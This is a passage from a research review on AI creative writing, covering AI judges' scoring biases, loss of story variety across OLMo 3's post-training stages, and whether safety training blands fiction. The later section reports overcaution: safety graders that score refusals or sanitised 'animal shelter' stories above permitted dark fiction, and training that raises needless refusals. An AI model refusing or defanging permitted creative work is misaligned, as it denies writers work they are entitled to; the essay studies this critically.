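The human ratings have weaknesses too. Each story received only about 2.2 ratings on average. About 91% of the raters were native Italian speakers, who could read the human stories either in English or in an Italian translation by Gemini 3 Pro. An AI translation could easily smooth out the features that distinguish a Reddit writer from a chatbot, so raters may have found the human and AI stories more alike than the originals were.

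The judge also ranked the human-written stories differently than people did. Its creativity scores had a rank correlation of 0.23 with people's, and its surprise scores 0.01. With so few ratings per story, even a good judge would have shown a fairly low correlation, but that doesn't explain why the correlation was so much lower for surprise than for elaboration (0.31). The judge's creativity scores seem to measure something different from people's. They were most closely related to its elaboration scores and unrelated to its surprise scores, whereas people linked creativity with novelty, originality and surprise.

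Tutone and colleagues measured predictability using perplexity, the exponential of a text's average surprise per token. A predictable text has low perplexity. Perplexity calculated with the judge's own model correlated negatively with all 11 of the judge's scores, weakly for creativity and surprise and moderately for originality and novelty. The judge therefore tended to give higher originality scores to stories whose words were easier for it to predict.

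People also tended to rate predictable stories slightly higher. Their ratings for effectiveness and elaboration had correlations of −0.23 and −0.21 with perplexity, which was measured with a different model, Llama 3 8B. These correlations cover human and AI stories together, so they could arise because AI stories are both more predictable and more polished. Among the AI stories alone, the judge's scores had a very weak *positive* correlation with perplexity, but those scores varied so little that almost any relationship would have been hard to detect.

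### What post-training does to a judge

Earlier work had already suggested that AI judges may favour familiar text. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite a 2024 study in which judges gave higher scores than people did to text the judges found easy to predict, whoever had written it. That could explain why judges prefer their own writing, which they find easy to predict. But all of this earlier work used finished models, so it could not show whether post-training had created the preference.

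Nik Khah and Bahreini tested two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo 2 and Zephyr, as base models and after each stage of post-training. The seven versions wrote 1,389 usable stories for ten prompts, such as a very short story about the last phone call ever made. Each version then judged 200 pairs of stories written by the other family. Base models can't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers ended the prompt just before the verdict and read the probabilities the model gave to "A" and "B". They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

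They then fitted the equation

$$p_x = a + b\,(s_x - s_y) + c\,(\log L_x - \log L_y),$$

where $p_x$ is the judge's probability of picking story $x$ over story $y$, $s$ is a story's average surprise per token under a base model, and $L$ is its length. A negative $b$ means that the judge favours the more predictable story when length is held fixed. If post-training gave judges a taste for predictable writing, $b$ should become more negative from one stage to the next.

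The models' writing became more predictable after training. As measured by the other family's base model, the trained versions' stories were 7% to 9% less surprising per token for OLMo 2 and 24% to 25% less surprising for Zephyr. The models' preferences as judges hardly changed. In the table, the third column multiplies the slope by the average difference in surprise within a pair, which was 0.40 for the stories that OLMo 2 judged and 0.33 for those that Zephyr judged.

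| Judge | Slope $b$ for "better" | Lean towards the more predictable story, average pair | Prefers a story to its scrambled words, asked "better" | Same check, asked "more creative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 base | −0.057 | 2.3 points | 100% | 95% |
| OLMo 2 SFT | −0.048 | 1.9 points | 97% | 47% |
| OLMo 2 DPO | −0.064 | 2.6 points | 98% | 47% |
| OLMo 2 final | −0.069 | 2.8 points | 98% | 48% |
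| Zephyr base | +0.024 | −0.8 points | 97% | 88% |
| Zephyr SFT | +0.023 | −0.8 points | 88% | 13% |
| Zephyr DPO | +0.076 | −2.5 points | 98% | 40% |

OLMo 2 already leaned towards predictable stories before post-training, and that lean grew by about half a point on an average pair afterwards. Zephyr leaned slightly towards less predictable stories both before and after post-training. With only ten prompts, the true shift could be larger. Nik Khah and Bahreini calculated, at 95% confidence, that post-training moved no judge towards the more predictable story by more than 2.7 points on an average pair, or about 5 points on the pairs that differed most. They warn that even this limit may be too low, because their method can understate uncertainty with so few prompts.

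These leans are smaller than the typicality bias in the HelpSteer ratings, where a difference of 0.6 in average log probability corresponded to about 9 points. Based on the judges' slopes, the same difference would correspond to about 4 points for the final OLMo 2 judge and about 5 points in the opposite direction for Zephyr's DPO judge. The comparison is rough because the two analyses used different texts and controls.

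Each pair also contained stories from two different stages of training. The trained versions wrote more predictably, so a judge that preferred their stories for other reasons would appear to prefer predictability. When the researchers adjusted for stage, using only the longer stories, the slopes of the last two OLMo 2 judges went from negative to just above zero. They therefore draw no conclusion about which way any judge leans and report only that they did not detect the predicted shift.

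The last two columns of the table show a much larger change. Before measuring taste, the researchers checked whether each judge preferred a story to the same words in random order. All seven passed when asked which text was better. When asked which was "more creative", both base models passed and all five trained judges failed. Four of the five mostly answered "A" regardless of which text came first, or came close to doing so. Zephyr's SFT judge chose the scrambled words 87% of the time and put almost all of its probability on the two permitted answers. Nik Khah and Bahreini suspect that it treated "creative" as meaning "unusual", whether or not the text made sense.

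The prompt for "better" contained a grammatical mistake, "The more better response is Response", but this doesn't explain the difference, because both SFT judges also passed when the grammar was corrected. No judge could reliably tell when a story had been written for a different prompt, even when asked which was better.

A judge that prefers word salad is not rewarding bland writing, but the preference shows that small trained models are risky judges of creativity, because their choices may be confident and unrelated to the quality of the story. On real stories, the judges' choices were more varied and sometimes sensible. Zephyr's SFT judge preferred a story about a silver pitcher to one that repeated its prompt and stopped mid-sentence, but it also picked a story that ended with a stray "Word count: 153".

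After post-training, both model families also favoured longer stories more strongly when asked which story was more creative, and the final versions' choices depended more on the order of the two stories than the base models' choices did. When asked which story was better, Zephyr again shifted towards longer stories, but OLMo 2 shifted towards shorter ones.

The study can't show how the judges used for today's rankings behave. Both model families date from 2023 and 2024 and are much smaller than Claude Sonnet 4. The stories were limited to 220 tokens, and some end in mid-sentence. No judge evaluated stories from its own family, so the experiment didn't test self-preference. It also measured only the shift from post-training, so it would miss any preference for predictable text that a judge had already learned as a base model.

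### Why judges might favour AI writing

A judge can favour AI stories for their polish, which usually accompanies predictability. Suppose it gives every polished story a 5 and every unpolished one a 4, and 95 of 100 AI stories are polished but only 50 of 100 human-written Reddit stories are. The AI stories would average 4.95 and the Reddit stories 4.50. Typing errors and clumsy sentences are hard for a language model to predict, so the unpolished stories would also tend to have higher perplexity. Scores would then correlate negatively with perplexity even though the judge ignored predictability.

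Polish could explain much of what Tutone and colleagues found. Fluency was one of the largest gaps between the judge's scores for AI and human stories, and a random sample of Reddit posts probably includes some careless writing. Detail may also have mattered, since the judge's creativity scores were closely tied to its scores for elaboration. But neither explains everything, because the AI stories' largest advantage was in novelty. Polish may have raised their novelty scores too, or the judge may rate the ideas themselves as fresher than people do.

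The studies also measure different kinds of predictability. Perplexity and the surprise score measure how predictable the next word is, while 100-Endings measures how predictable the plot's outcome is. A model can describe two sisters' reunion in unusual language even if readers could tell from the second paragraph that they would meet again. A judge that doesn't favor predictable wording could still give that story a high score if its rubric doesn't cover tension.

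These results are compatible. The EQ-Bench judge's scores apparently don't depend on how soon an ending becomes obvious, Llama 3.3 scores AI stories higher for reasons that remain unclear, and post-training did not noticeably make two small models' wording more predictable. Researchers could use Tutone and colleagues' public data to compare Llama 3.3's scores for human and AI stories with the same perplexity. If the gap disappeared, predictability or something closely tied to it would be the likely cause; otherwise, the cause would have to be some other feature of AI writing.

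The cause matters to a developer who trains a model on a judge's scores. If the judge rewards polish, the model can write strange, tense, varied stories and still score well, as long as the prose is clean. If the judge rewards the style of AI models, training would make the model's stories more like those of other models, which are already very similar to each other.

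## At which stage of training does variety disappear?

If preference ratings make a model's writing more uniform, variety should fall when developers train the model on those ratings. An early experiment in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared models after SFT with models that had also gone through RLHF. The RLHF models wrote less varied summaries, both when they answered one prompt repeatedly and when they answered different prompts. But as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) points out, the experiment found no meaningful difference in variety for general instructions.

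Newer evidence on fiction points to an earlier stage. In stories by OLMo 3, a 2025 model from the Allen Institute for AI, most of the variety disappears during SFT, before the model has learned from any preferences. Training on ratings can't have caused that loss directly, though it may have contributed indirectly. The preference stage then removes some of the remaining variety.

### Thirteen versions of one model

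The Allen Institute publishes OLMo 3's training data and a copy of the model from each stage of training. This allowed Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, to measure variety stage by stage. They tested 13 versions of the model with 7 billion parameters. One was the base model, and the others came from three routes of post-training:

- **Think** models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their SFT stage used about 2.3 million examples, all written by two other models, QwQ 32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO came next, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.
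- **Instruct** models answer directly. Their SFT stage started from the Think model as it stood after SFT, and used about 2.2 million examples from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. The later stages were DPO and the same kind of reinforcement learning.
- **RL-Zero** models skip SFT and DPO. The developers applied reinforcement learning straight to the base model, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or a general mixture.

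Each version answered every prompt 16 times, on 15 tasks that ranged from school mathematics to stories for r/WritingPrompts. Karouzos and colleagues removed the written reasoning, then measured variety mainly by the average distance between the embeddings of the 16 final answers.

| Change in variety, as a share of the base model's | Think, all tasks | Instruct, all tasks | Think, stories | Instruct, stories |
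|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | −62% | −38% | −56% | −49% |
| DPO | −4% | −23% | −6% | −9% |
| Reinforcement learning | +4% | −5% | −1% | −4% |
| Variety left at the end | 38% | 34% | 37% | 37% |

The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's variety on average, and about 100% on stories.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between Think and Instruct to the models' training examples. Think learned from two related teachers that write alike, so its variety fell sharply at SFT, leaving little for DPO to remove. Instruct had more variety left when it reached DPO and lost more of it there.

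The Instruct figure for SFT is the net result of two rounds. On stories, the average distance fell from 0.540 to 0.240 in the Think round, then rose to 0.276 in the Instruct round. Variety rose in that second round on 13 of the 15 tasks, so imitating examples evidently doesn't always make a model more uniform.

### Better stories, but fewer kinds

Karouzos and colleagues also had an AI judge, GPT-4.1 mini, compare each version's stories with the base model's.

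| Version | Effective number of different stories out of 16 (Vendi Score) | Win rate against the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.9 | – |
| Think, after SFT | 2.9 | 96.8% |
| Think, after DPO | 2.6 | 98.0% |
| Think, final | 2.6 | 97.3% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.2 | 93.1% |
| Instruct, after DPO | 2.8 | 96.9% |
| Instruct, final | 2.6 | 97.3% |
| RL-Zero (six versions) | 6.7–7.0 | 49–55% |

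This is the clearest picture so far of the trade-off between quality and variety in fiction. It measures both on the same prompts at every stage of one model's training, so differences in model size or design can't explain the pattern. A trained model is the better choice for someone who wants a single story, but 16 of its stories amount to fewer than three effectively distinct ones, compared with almost seven for the base model.

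But the results don't show that ratings caused the loss. SFT accounts for 88% of the total fall in average distance on stories for Think and 78% for Instruct, and in that stage a model copies examples without learning which of two answers anyone preferred. Even the DPO stage is weak evidence about human taste, because most of the pairs come from Delta Learning, a method that treats a stronger model's answer as the better one and a weaker model's as the worse one. Instruct's data also include pairs judged by a GPT model. Karouzos and colleagues mention no human ratings at either stage.

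The win rates make DPO look less useful than it probably was, because they bunch up near 100%. If the judge's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the Instruct model's gain in score from DPO was

$$\log\frac{0.969}{0.031} - \log\frac{0.931}{0.069} \approx 0.84,$$

so the version after DPO would beat the version after SFT in about 70% of direct comparisons. DPO therefore seems to have bought a real improvement, at least in this judge's opinion, for a fairly small further loss of variety.

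It is also unclear how much of the base model's variety was worth keeping. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured the loss of variety again using only correct answers. On HumanEval, a programming test, less than 10% of the Think model's loss remained, because most of the base model's variety had come from its mistakes. On IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions about format, 83% remained. Stories have no correct answers, so nobody knows where they fall in this range.

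One measure suggests that some of the base model's stories were poor. They scored only 0.23 for distinct words and phrases, while the final models' stories scored about 0.80. Karouzos and colleagues take this to mean that trained models tell similar stories in varied language. It could also mean that the base model got stuck repeating itself, as base models often do in long outputs. If it repeated different text in each attempt, the 16 stories would have been very different from one another but of little use to a reader.

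The sampling temperature may affect which stage appears responsible for the loss of variety. Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 for every version. In the tests by Thennal D K and Hatzel, raising the temperature made an SFT version of OLMo 3 7B much more varied but had little effect after DPO. At a temperature of 1.0, SFT might therefore appear to reduce variety less, and DPO more. Karouzos and colleagues report that the base model's Vendi Score on stories rises from 6.9 to 7.9 at that temperature, but a fair test would need the same comparison for the SFT versions.

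### Continuing other people's stories

A second study of OLMo, *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), looked at the writing itself. It used 3,023 human-written stories from *The New Yorker* and 330 from Tell Me a Story and StoryStar, the two amateur collections that Sui and colleagues also used. The researchers cut off the stories at four points, from 40% to 90% of the way through, and had a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model write the rest five times from each point. They then compared these continuations with the original text.

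To measure theme, the researchers calculated the distance between each sentence's embedding and the previous one's. They then divided the standard deviation of these distances by their average. A low figure means that the theme changes by a similar amount from each sentence to the next, while a writer who stays with one subject for a while and then changes it abruptly gets a high figure. They measured style with embeddings designed to ignore content. The table shows the results for *The New Yorker*.

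| Measure | Authors | Base | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of thematic jumps | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Variance of style across stories (authors = 1) | 1 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Variance of style among five continuations of one opening (base = 1) | – | 1 | 0.83 | 0.37–0.43 | 0.37–0.43 |

All three measures fall, but not all at the same stage. Style narrows mostly at SFT when compared across different stories, and mostly at DPO when compared across repeated attempts at the same story, which is closer to what Karouzos and colleagues measured. They also cite a 2025 paper in which Peeperkorn and others found the steepest drop at DPO in a test of narrative generation.

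These findings conflict less than they seem to. Karouzos and colleagues' main measure mostly reflects what a story is about, while Li and colleagues' style measure is meant to exclude subject matter. A model could therefore narrow to a few plots during SFT and to a single voice during DPO. When a model continues a given opening, the opening already sets the characters, subject and tone, which leaves less for SFT to narrow. The two studies also used models of different sizes.

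The base model's continuations varied six times as much in style across stories as the human continuations did, so SFT probably removed a lot of erratic writing along with any valuable variety. By the end of training, the model's continuations varied about half as much as the human ones.

Emotion overshot in a similar way. A classifier gave each sentence one main emotion, and the researchers grouped the labels into families.

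| Share of sentences | Authors | Base | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral | 29% | 13% | 45% |

The base model was more melodramatic than the magazine's authors, and the final model was much flatter, though sadness and warmth stayed fairly stable after SFT. The flattening roughly matches the common complaint that AI fiction avoids conflict, but a classifier that labels one sentence at a time could easily miss tension that builds without any openly emotional sentence.

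The overshoot may be partly specific to OLMo. Li and colleagues also compared base and trained versions of Qwen2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. On *The New Yorker*, the combined share of conflict, surprise and curiosity fell in all three models, from 55–68% to 33–39%. That is a little below the human writers' 41%, whereas OLMo ended up at half the human level.

Training also made OLMo adapt its style less to the story it was given. The largest difference in style between any two of the three collections was 0.61 on the researchers' measure when people wrote the endings, but 0.01 when the final model did. The model continued openings from *The New Yorker* and a self-publishing site in almost the same style, which was closer to that of the amateur collections than to the magazine's.

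Li and colleagues did not ask readers for their opinions and make no claim about the quality of the stories. They list raters' tastes as one of several possible causes but do not claim that any of them is the actual cause.

### Examples written by other models

The simplest rival explanation is that models learn to write alike because their training examples are alike. SFT trains a model to match the distribution of its examples, so if the examples vary little, the model's writing should too, whatever raters prefer.

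Skobelev and colleagues put this into mathematical form. They measure repetition by the probability that two answers to the same prompt match. If $p(a)$ is the share of answer $a$ among the people (or other source) that the model should imitate, and $q(a)$ is its share among the model's answers, then

$$C(p) = \sum_a p(a)^2, \qquad C(q) = \sum_a q(a)^2, \qquad R = \frac{C(q)}{C(p)}.$$

A model with a ratio $R$ of 1 is exactly as varied as its target. If $R$ is above 1, the model repeats itself too much, and if $R$ is below 1, the model is too varied, or over-dispersed.

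Suppose that 90% of people give answer A and 10% give answer B, so that two people agree with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. A model that always answers A varies less than people do and has a ratio of $1/0.82 \approx 1.22$. A model that has barely learned the task and picks each answer half the time varies more than people do and has a ratio of $0.5/0.82 \approx 0.61$.

Skobelev and colleagues show that the expected ratio over many training runs is

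$$\mathbb{E}[R] = 1 + \frac{1}{C(p)}\Big[\text{variance} + \|b\|^2 + 2\,p \cdot b\Big],$$

where $b$ is the average error in the model's probabilities and the variance is the amount by which they differ between runs. The variance and the squared error can only push the model towards repetition. The last term can be negative, and it is when the model gives too little probability to the commonest answers. In the example of the half-and-half model, with no variance between runs, the squared error is 0.32 and the last term is −0.64, so the model is too varied. SFT therefore has no built-in tendency to make a model more uniform.

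They also prove that the gap between $C(p)$ and $C(q)$ is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model, so a model that fits its target closely must have nearly the right amount of variety. Consistent with this, three of the four small chatbots they tested answered opinion surveys much too uniformly, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, but all four came within 10% of the human level after training on more than about 3,000 real answers. A little training could do harm, though. Qwen3.5 2B, which started closest to the human level, reached a ratio of 2.22 on one survey before it recovered.

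The evidence for over-dispersion comes from programming problems and an artificial language. Before Skobelev and colleagues trained them further, the two Qwen models wrote more varied programs than people did, and the training brought them closer to the human level. Those models had already been through Qwen's own post-training. The researchers also saw too much variety in very small models they had trained from scratch on little data in the artificial language. They tested no fiction, so there is no evidence yet of SFT making a story model too varied.

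A model can be as varied as its training examples and still lack variety if the examples do. Suppose people spread their stories evenly over ten plots, while the models that write the training examples spread theirs evenly over three. Two human stories then share a plot 10% of the time, and two example stories 33% of the time. A student model that imitates the examples perfectly will repeat plots as often as they do, a ratio of 1, but 3.3 times as often as people do.

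This could well have happened to OLMo's Think models, and it fits the rise in variety when the Instruct round added more sources. But Karouzos and colleagues did not compare otherwise identical models trained on two teachers and on ten. Besides having more teachers, the Instruct set left out the reasoning and added examples in which the model calls software tools. Both routes also ended with about the same variety, so more teachers may delay the loss without preventing it.

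Ratings could still be indirectly responsible. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on human preferences before GPT-4 wrote any of OLMo's examples. If that training made GPT-4's stories less varied, OLMo would have picked up the result during SFT. Measuring OLMo after each stage can't settle this, because the loss would appear to come from the examples even if the ratings used to train GPT-4 had caused it.

### Chat templates and written reasoning

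An assistant receives each request inside a chat template, a fixed set of markers that show where the user's message ends and the reply begins. Base models usually receive plain text. Karouzos and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Yun and others that attributes some of the loss of variety to the template. This may be because the markers put the model in the same helpful role every time, whereas plain text could be the start of a thriller, a diary or a forum post.

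In *Narrative Flattening*, the base model received only the opening of the story, while the trained models received it inside a template with an instruction to continue. Li and colleagues therefore treat the change from base to SFT as the combined effect of training and format. The template can't explain the further fall in variety at DPO, because the versions before and after that stage used the same one.

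Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning that Think models write before an answer reduces variety. They filled in an empty reasoning section so that the model had to answer at once. They concluded that this did not bring variety back, but their figures differ by task. Average distance roughly doubled on the three summarising tasks, though the summaries became much worse. On stories it rose from 0.199 to 0.245, which is about 13% of what the Think model had lost, while the win rate against the base model fell from 97.3% to 93.3%. Planning a story first may therefore make it slightly more formulaic, but most of the loss remains without that planning.

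### An objective that favours one answer

The usual goal of preference training and reinforcement learning can also remove variety, whatever the raters' tastes. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that a model that loses variety in these stages has often reached the goal its developers set. The mechanism is the same as in preference collapse, and it is stronger when $\beta$ is smaller. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that $\beta$ may be as low as 0.001. At that value, scoring 0.01 higher than a rival multiplies a response's probability relative to that rival by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

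When stories get equal scores, reinforcement learning keeps them in the same proportions as in the starting model, whatever the value of $\beta$. It therefore can't restore variety that SFT has removed unless rare stories score higher than common ones.

Researchers had often blamed the loss of variety on the direction in which the penalty measures KL divergence, which is not symmetric. The usual direction is thought to settle on one kind of answer, and the reverse to cover many. GX-Chen and colleagues show that, under common settings, both tend to concentrate probability on a single high-scoring region.

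This explanation fits some of OLMo's results. Reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's variety from the Instruct model's solutions to school mathematics problems, where the reward depends on getting the right answer. It hardly changed the variety of the stories, which probably earned no reward at that stage. But the explanation only covers training on a reward or on preferences, so it can't account for the large loss of variety during SFT.

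### Where the lighthouse keepers came from

It may be possible to trace models' habit of using the name Elias back to the training data. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked each of four current models for a story 5,000 times, with requests as short as "Write a story". Of the 20,000 stories, 51% contained the word "lighthouse", 26.5% contained the name Elias, and 88.3% contained at least one of 11 stock words, which included those two as well as "Mara", "keeper" and "clockmaker".

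One of the four models was a version of OLMo 3, so Hamilton and Mimno could search its training data. The stock words were rare in the text used to train the base model. In the post-training data, they found 78,958 stories, of which only about 3,000 contained any of the 11 words.

| Stage | Stories in the data | Share with a stock word |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| DPO | 6,876 | 8.0% |
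| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

Narrow examples alone can't explain this. If the model had copied the mixture in its SFT data, about 3% of its stories would contain a stock word. A later step or the very short prompt must have made stock words more common.

The objective could do so even if raters had only a mild preference. Suppose a model writes such stories 3% of the time after SFT and 88% of the time at the end of training. The odds have risen from 0.03 to 7.3, a factor of about 240. With $\beta = 0.1$, this takes a score gap of $0.1 \times \log 240 \approx 0.55$, which corresponds to raters preferring the stock story in 63% of comparisons. The 3% is an assumption, and the 88% is an average over four different models, so the example shows only that a large effect doesn't require raters to strongly prefer lighthouse stories.

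The rising shares in the table are weaker evidence of that taste than they seem. For the DPO data, Hamilton and Mimno counted words only in the accepted response of each pair. DPO trains a model on the contrast between the accepted and rejected responses, so the 8.0% figure implies a push towards lighthouses only if the rejected stories mentioned them less often. Counting the words in the rejected stories too would show whether the preference data favoured them.

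Hamilton and Mimno suggest a different reason for the amplification. Many of the other stories in the data are fan fiction about copyrighted characters, or contain crude humour and sexual material. A model that learned to avoid this material would have little left to imitate except harmless, generic stories, and one about a lonely man tending a lamp would be among the safest.

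## Do safety training and safety graders make fiction blander?

A safety grader can easily favour a cautious story over a better, darker one, and writers who tried chatbots in 2023 often got refusals and forced happy endings. It is much less clear how much safety training contributes to bland AI fiction in general. Developers usually train a model to be helpful and safe at the same time, and the studies that attribute blandness to safety training compare models that also differ in other ways.

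### How the cautious story wins

A safety grader doesn't score quality, so an excellent dark story that follows the rules can at best score the same as a refusal, and it scores lower if the grader flags it by mistake.

Adding a quality rating may not be enough to fix this. Suppose a user asks for a story narrated by a torturer, and a developer scores three possible replies. The first is a refusal, the second is a story in which the torturer repents on the first page, and the third is a frightening, well-written story that follows the rules. A safety grader takes 10 points off any reply it flags as a violation. Because the developer has tuned it to miss very few violations, it wrongly flags 30% of stories like the third, 2% of stories like the second and no refusals.

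| Reply | Quality rating (0–10) | Average safety deduction | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Animal shelter | 6 | −0.2 | 5.8 |
| Dark story | 8 | −3.0 | 5.0 |

The dark story comes first on quality and last on safety. The combined score puts the refusal last, as most readers would, but it puts the animal shelter first. In general, the dark story wins only if

$$Q_d - Q_c > P\,(f_d - f_c),$$

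where $Q_d$ and $Q_c$ are the quality ratings of the dark and the cautious story, $f_d$ and $f_c$ are the rates at which the grader wrongly flags them, and $P$ is the penalty. Here the left side is 2 and the right side is 2.8. The developer could reverse the result by halving the penalty, which would also weaken the deterrent against real violations, or by getting the false alarms on dark stories below 22%.

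These averages would decide how two models rank, but training on the combined score might not teach a model to write about animal shelters. If the grader always flags the same dark stories, perhaps because they mention blood, the other 70% keep all 8 points and beat the cautious story. A model could then learn to write frightening stories without blood. The cautious story wins in training only if the model can't learn which dark stories the grader will wrongly flag.

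### What OpenAI's 2025 rules allowed

OpenAI's 2025 rules for its models would probably have allowed the torturer's story. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an early 2025 version of those rules, lists only one kind of prohibited content, sexual material involving minors. The next category, restricted content, includes hazardous information and sensitive personal data. A thriller therefore couldn't contain a working recipe for a nerve agent, but neither category rules out murder, cruelty or despair. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says that people should be able to create "without arbitrary restrictions".

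The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as one of its goals. This goal could discourage fiction that the content rules permit, because a story can embarrass the company without hurting anyone.

### Tests of needless refusal

A grader that looks only for violations counts refusing a harmless request as a success, so researchers have built separate tests that penalise such refusals. XSTest, by Röttger and colleagues (2023), contains 250 safe prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program), and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. OR-Bench, by Cui and colleagues (2024), applies the same idea to about 80,000 prompts that a language model wrote.

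Only a small part of XSTest concerns fiction, such as its questions about killing in video games and the private lives of fictional characters. Neither test scores the quality of a story, so a model that accepted the torturer request but wrote the animal shelter story would pass.

Safety training doesn't have to make a model refuse many more ordinary requests. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025), Janiak, Moska and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B, a 2023 model, on a mixture of general instructions and safety examples. On one set of harmful requests, the model gave unsafe answers 91% of the time after SFT and less than 3% of the time after DPO. It needlessly refused no more than 2.2% of ordinary instructions. This was an easier test than XSTest, because those instructions were not written to look dangerous.

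Pushing the training harder did increase needless refusals. When Janiak and colleagues used a reinforcement learning method called PPO, these refusals rose steeply once the model drifted beyond a certain distance from its starting point, so the researchers had to limit the drift. A small penalty weight $\beta$ allows more drift, so it may make a model needlessly cautious as well as repetitive.

### Villains who shout

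A model can also accept a dark role and play it badly. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. For example, Jean Valjean of *Les Misérables* counts as a moral paragon, and the sadistic boy king Joffrey Baratheon counts as a villain. Each model received a character profile, a scene and an instruction to play the part as an expert actor.

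An AI judge then looked for speech, actions and thoughts that didn't fit the character's listed traits, and gave each inconsistency a severity from 1 to 5. The score for fidelity to the character was

$$S = 5 - 0.5D - 0.1D_m + 0.15T,$$

where $D$ is the sum of the severities, $D_m$ is the highest single severity, and $T$ is the number of times the character speaks. The last term compensates for the fact that a longer dialogue has more room for mistakes.

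| Moral level | Average fidelity | Share of portrayals in the full collection |
|---|---|---|
| Paragons | 3.21 | 23.6% |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 | 46.3% |
| Egoists | 2.71 | 27.5% |
| Villains | 2.62 | 2.6% |

The pattern held whether the prompt addressed the model as the character or as someone playing the character. Letting models reason before they answered did not help.

The gap of 0.59 between paragons and villains is fairly small. One extra minor inconsistency per character would account for most of it, and so would four fewer lines of dialogue, because each line adds 0.15 to the score. The measure also depends on what the judge counts as in character for a villain, which can be odd. In one scene from a fantasy novel, the shapeshifting queen Maeve takes on other characters' forms to seduce the king Erawan. When the model GLM-4.6 had her impersonate Erawan's brother instead, the judge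 took off 4 points, partly because it rated the trick as reckless.

Yi and colleagues blame safety training for the decline. They note that negative traits drew a higher average penalty (3.41) than positive ones (3.16), and that the worst-scoring villain traits included hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness, which conflict with training a model to be helpful and honest. This explanation involves more than safety, because developers would train assistants to be helpful even if nobody worried about harm.

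The largest drop in fidelity, 0.43, came between flawed-but-good characters and egoists, who put themselves first. The drop between egoists and villains, who set out to hurt people, was only 0.09. If models were mainly avoiding harm, the second drop should have been the largest.

The penalties for individual traits fit the safety explanation even less well.

| Trait | Penalty for paragons | Flawed but good | Egoists | Villains |
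|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal | 3.43 | 3.42 | 3.59 | 3.74 |
| Ambitious | 3.31 | 3.03 | 3.33 | 3.51 |
| Manipulative | – | 3.06 | 3.42 | 3.39 |
| Cruel | – | – | 3.46 | 3.33 |

Loyal characters drew higher penalties than cruel or manipulative ones, even when the loyal characters were paragons and the others were villains. The 3.74 for loyal villains is imprecise because it comes from only 23 characters, but the figure for loyal paragons comes from 110. No safety rule discourages loyalty. Models may find traits like loyalty and ambition harder to show in a short scene because these traits depend on what a character does over time.

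Some very violent characters scored well. Francis Begbie, the brawler in *Trainspotting*, had one of the lowest penalties of any villain, at 1.29. In the scene with Maeve and Erawan, Claude Opus 4.1 replaced the battle of wits with a clichéd shouting match full of insults, threats and shoving. Yi and colleagues suggest that safety training discourages deceptive language more than aggression. That is possible, but a grader that flags violence would be unlikely to push a model from scheming towards threats.

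The comparison between models is also weak evidence. Yi and colleagues stress that Claude, which they describe as strongly aligned for safety, ranks much lower for villains than for general conversation. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 2.56 for villains and Grok 4 scored 2.54, while DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3 Max scored lower than any Claude model. GLM improved from 2.55 to 2.96 between versions 4.5 and 4.6, a bigger gap than between Claude and Grok. Its developer might have made the safety training more sensitive to context, as Yi and colleagues speculate, or added more role-play to the training data. They did not compare one model before and after safety training, which would be a better test.

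### Are human stories already kind?

In *The Storyteller in the Model*, Rigby, Saremi and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation for the weak villains. They argue that stories about helpful, well-meaning characters dominate human writing, so a model learns to favour such characters before safety training begins. They also describe safety training as a product of the same body of text.

Villains are rare in the collection that Yi and colleagues used, at 2.6% of 54,591 portrayals. But rarity can't explain the whole pattern, because models portrayed paragons much better than egoists even though egoists are slightly more common in the collection. The collection may not reflect what models learn from, since it is a small sample of fiction and models learn from much more than fiction. A defender of the theory could also say that novels tend to show a hero's thoughts and a selfish character's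 deeds, which would give a model less to imitate when it speaks as an egoist.

A more serious problem is that, if the theory were right, base models would write gentle fiction. When Li and colleagues compared OLMo's training stages, the base model wrote far more conflict than the human authors did, and the flattening came in later stages. Rigby and colleagues partly anticipate this objection, conceding that post-training changes a model so much that it is hard to trace a tendency back to the original text. Their paper reviews other people's studies and includes no new experiments.

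The two explanations can be hard to tell apart in finished stories. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, asked GPT-4o mini for 50 stories for each of 236 countries, with prompts such as "a 1500 word potential Norwegian story". Most of the 11,800 stories had the same plot, in which someone lives in or returns to a small town, finds that the community has lost touch with its traditions, and puts things right by organising an event. In one story for Ghana, the young people are absorbed in their smartphones until the heroine teaches everyone the traditional dances. The stories contain almost no romance and sanitise real conflicts.

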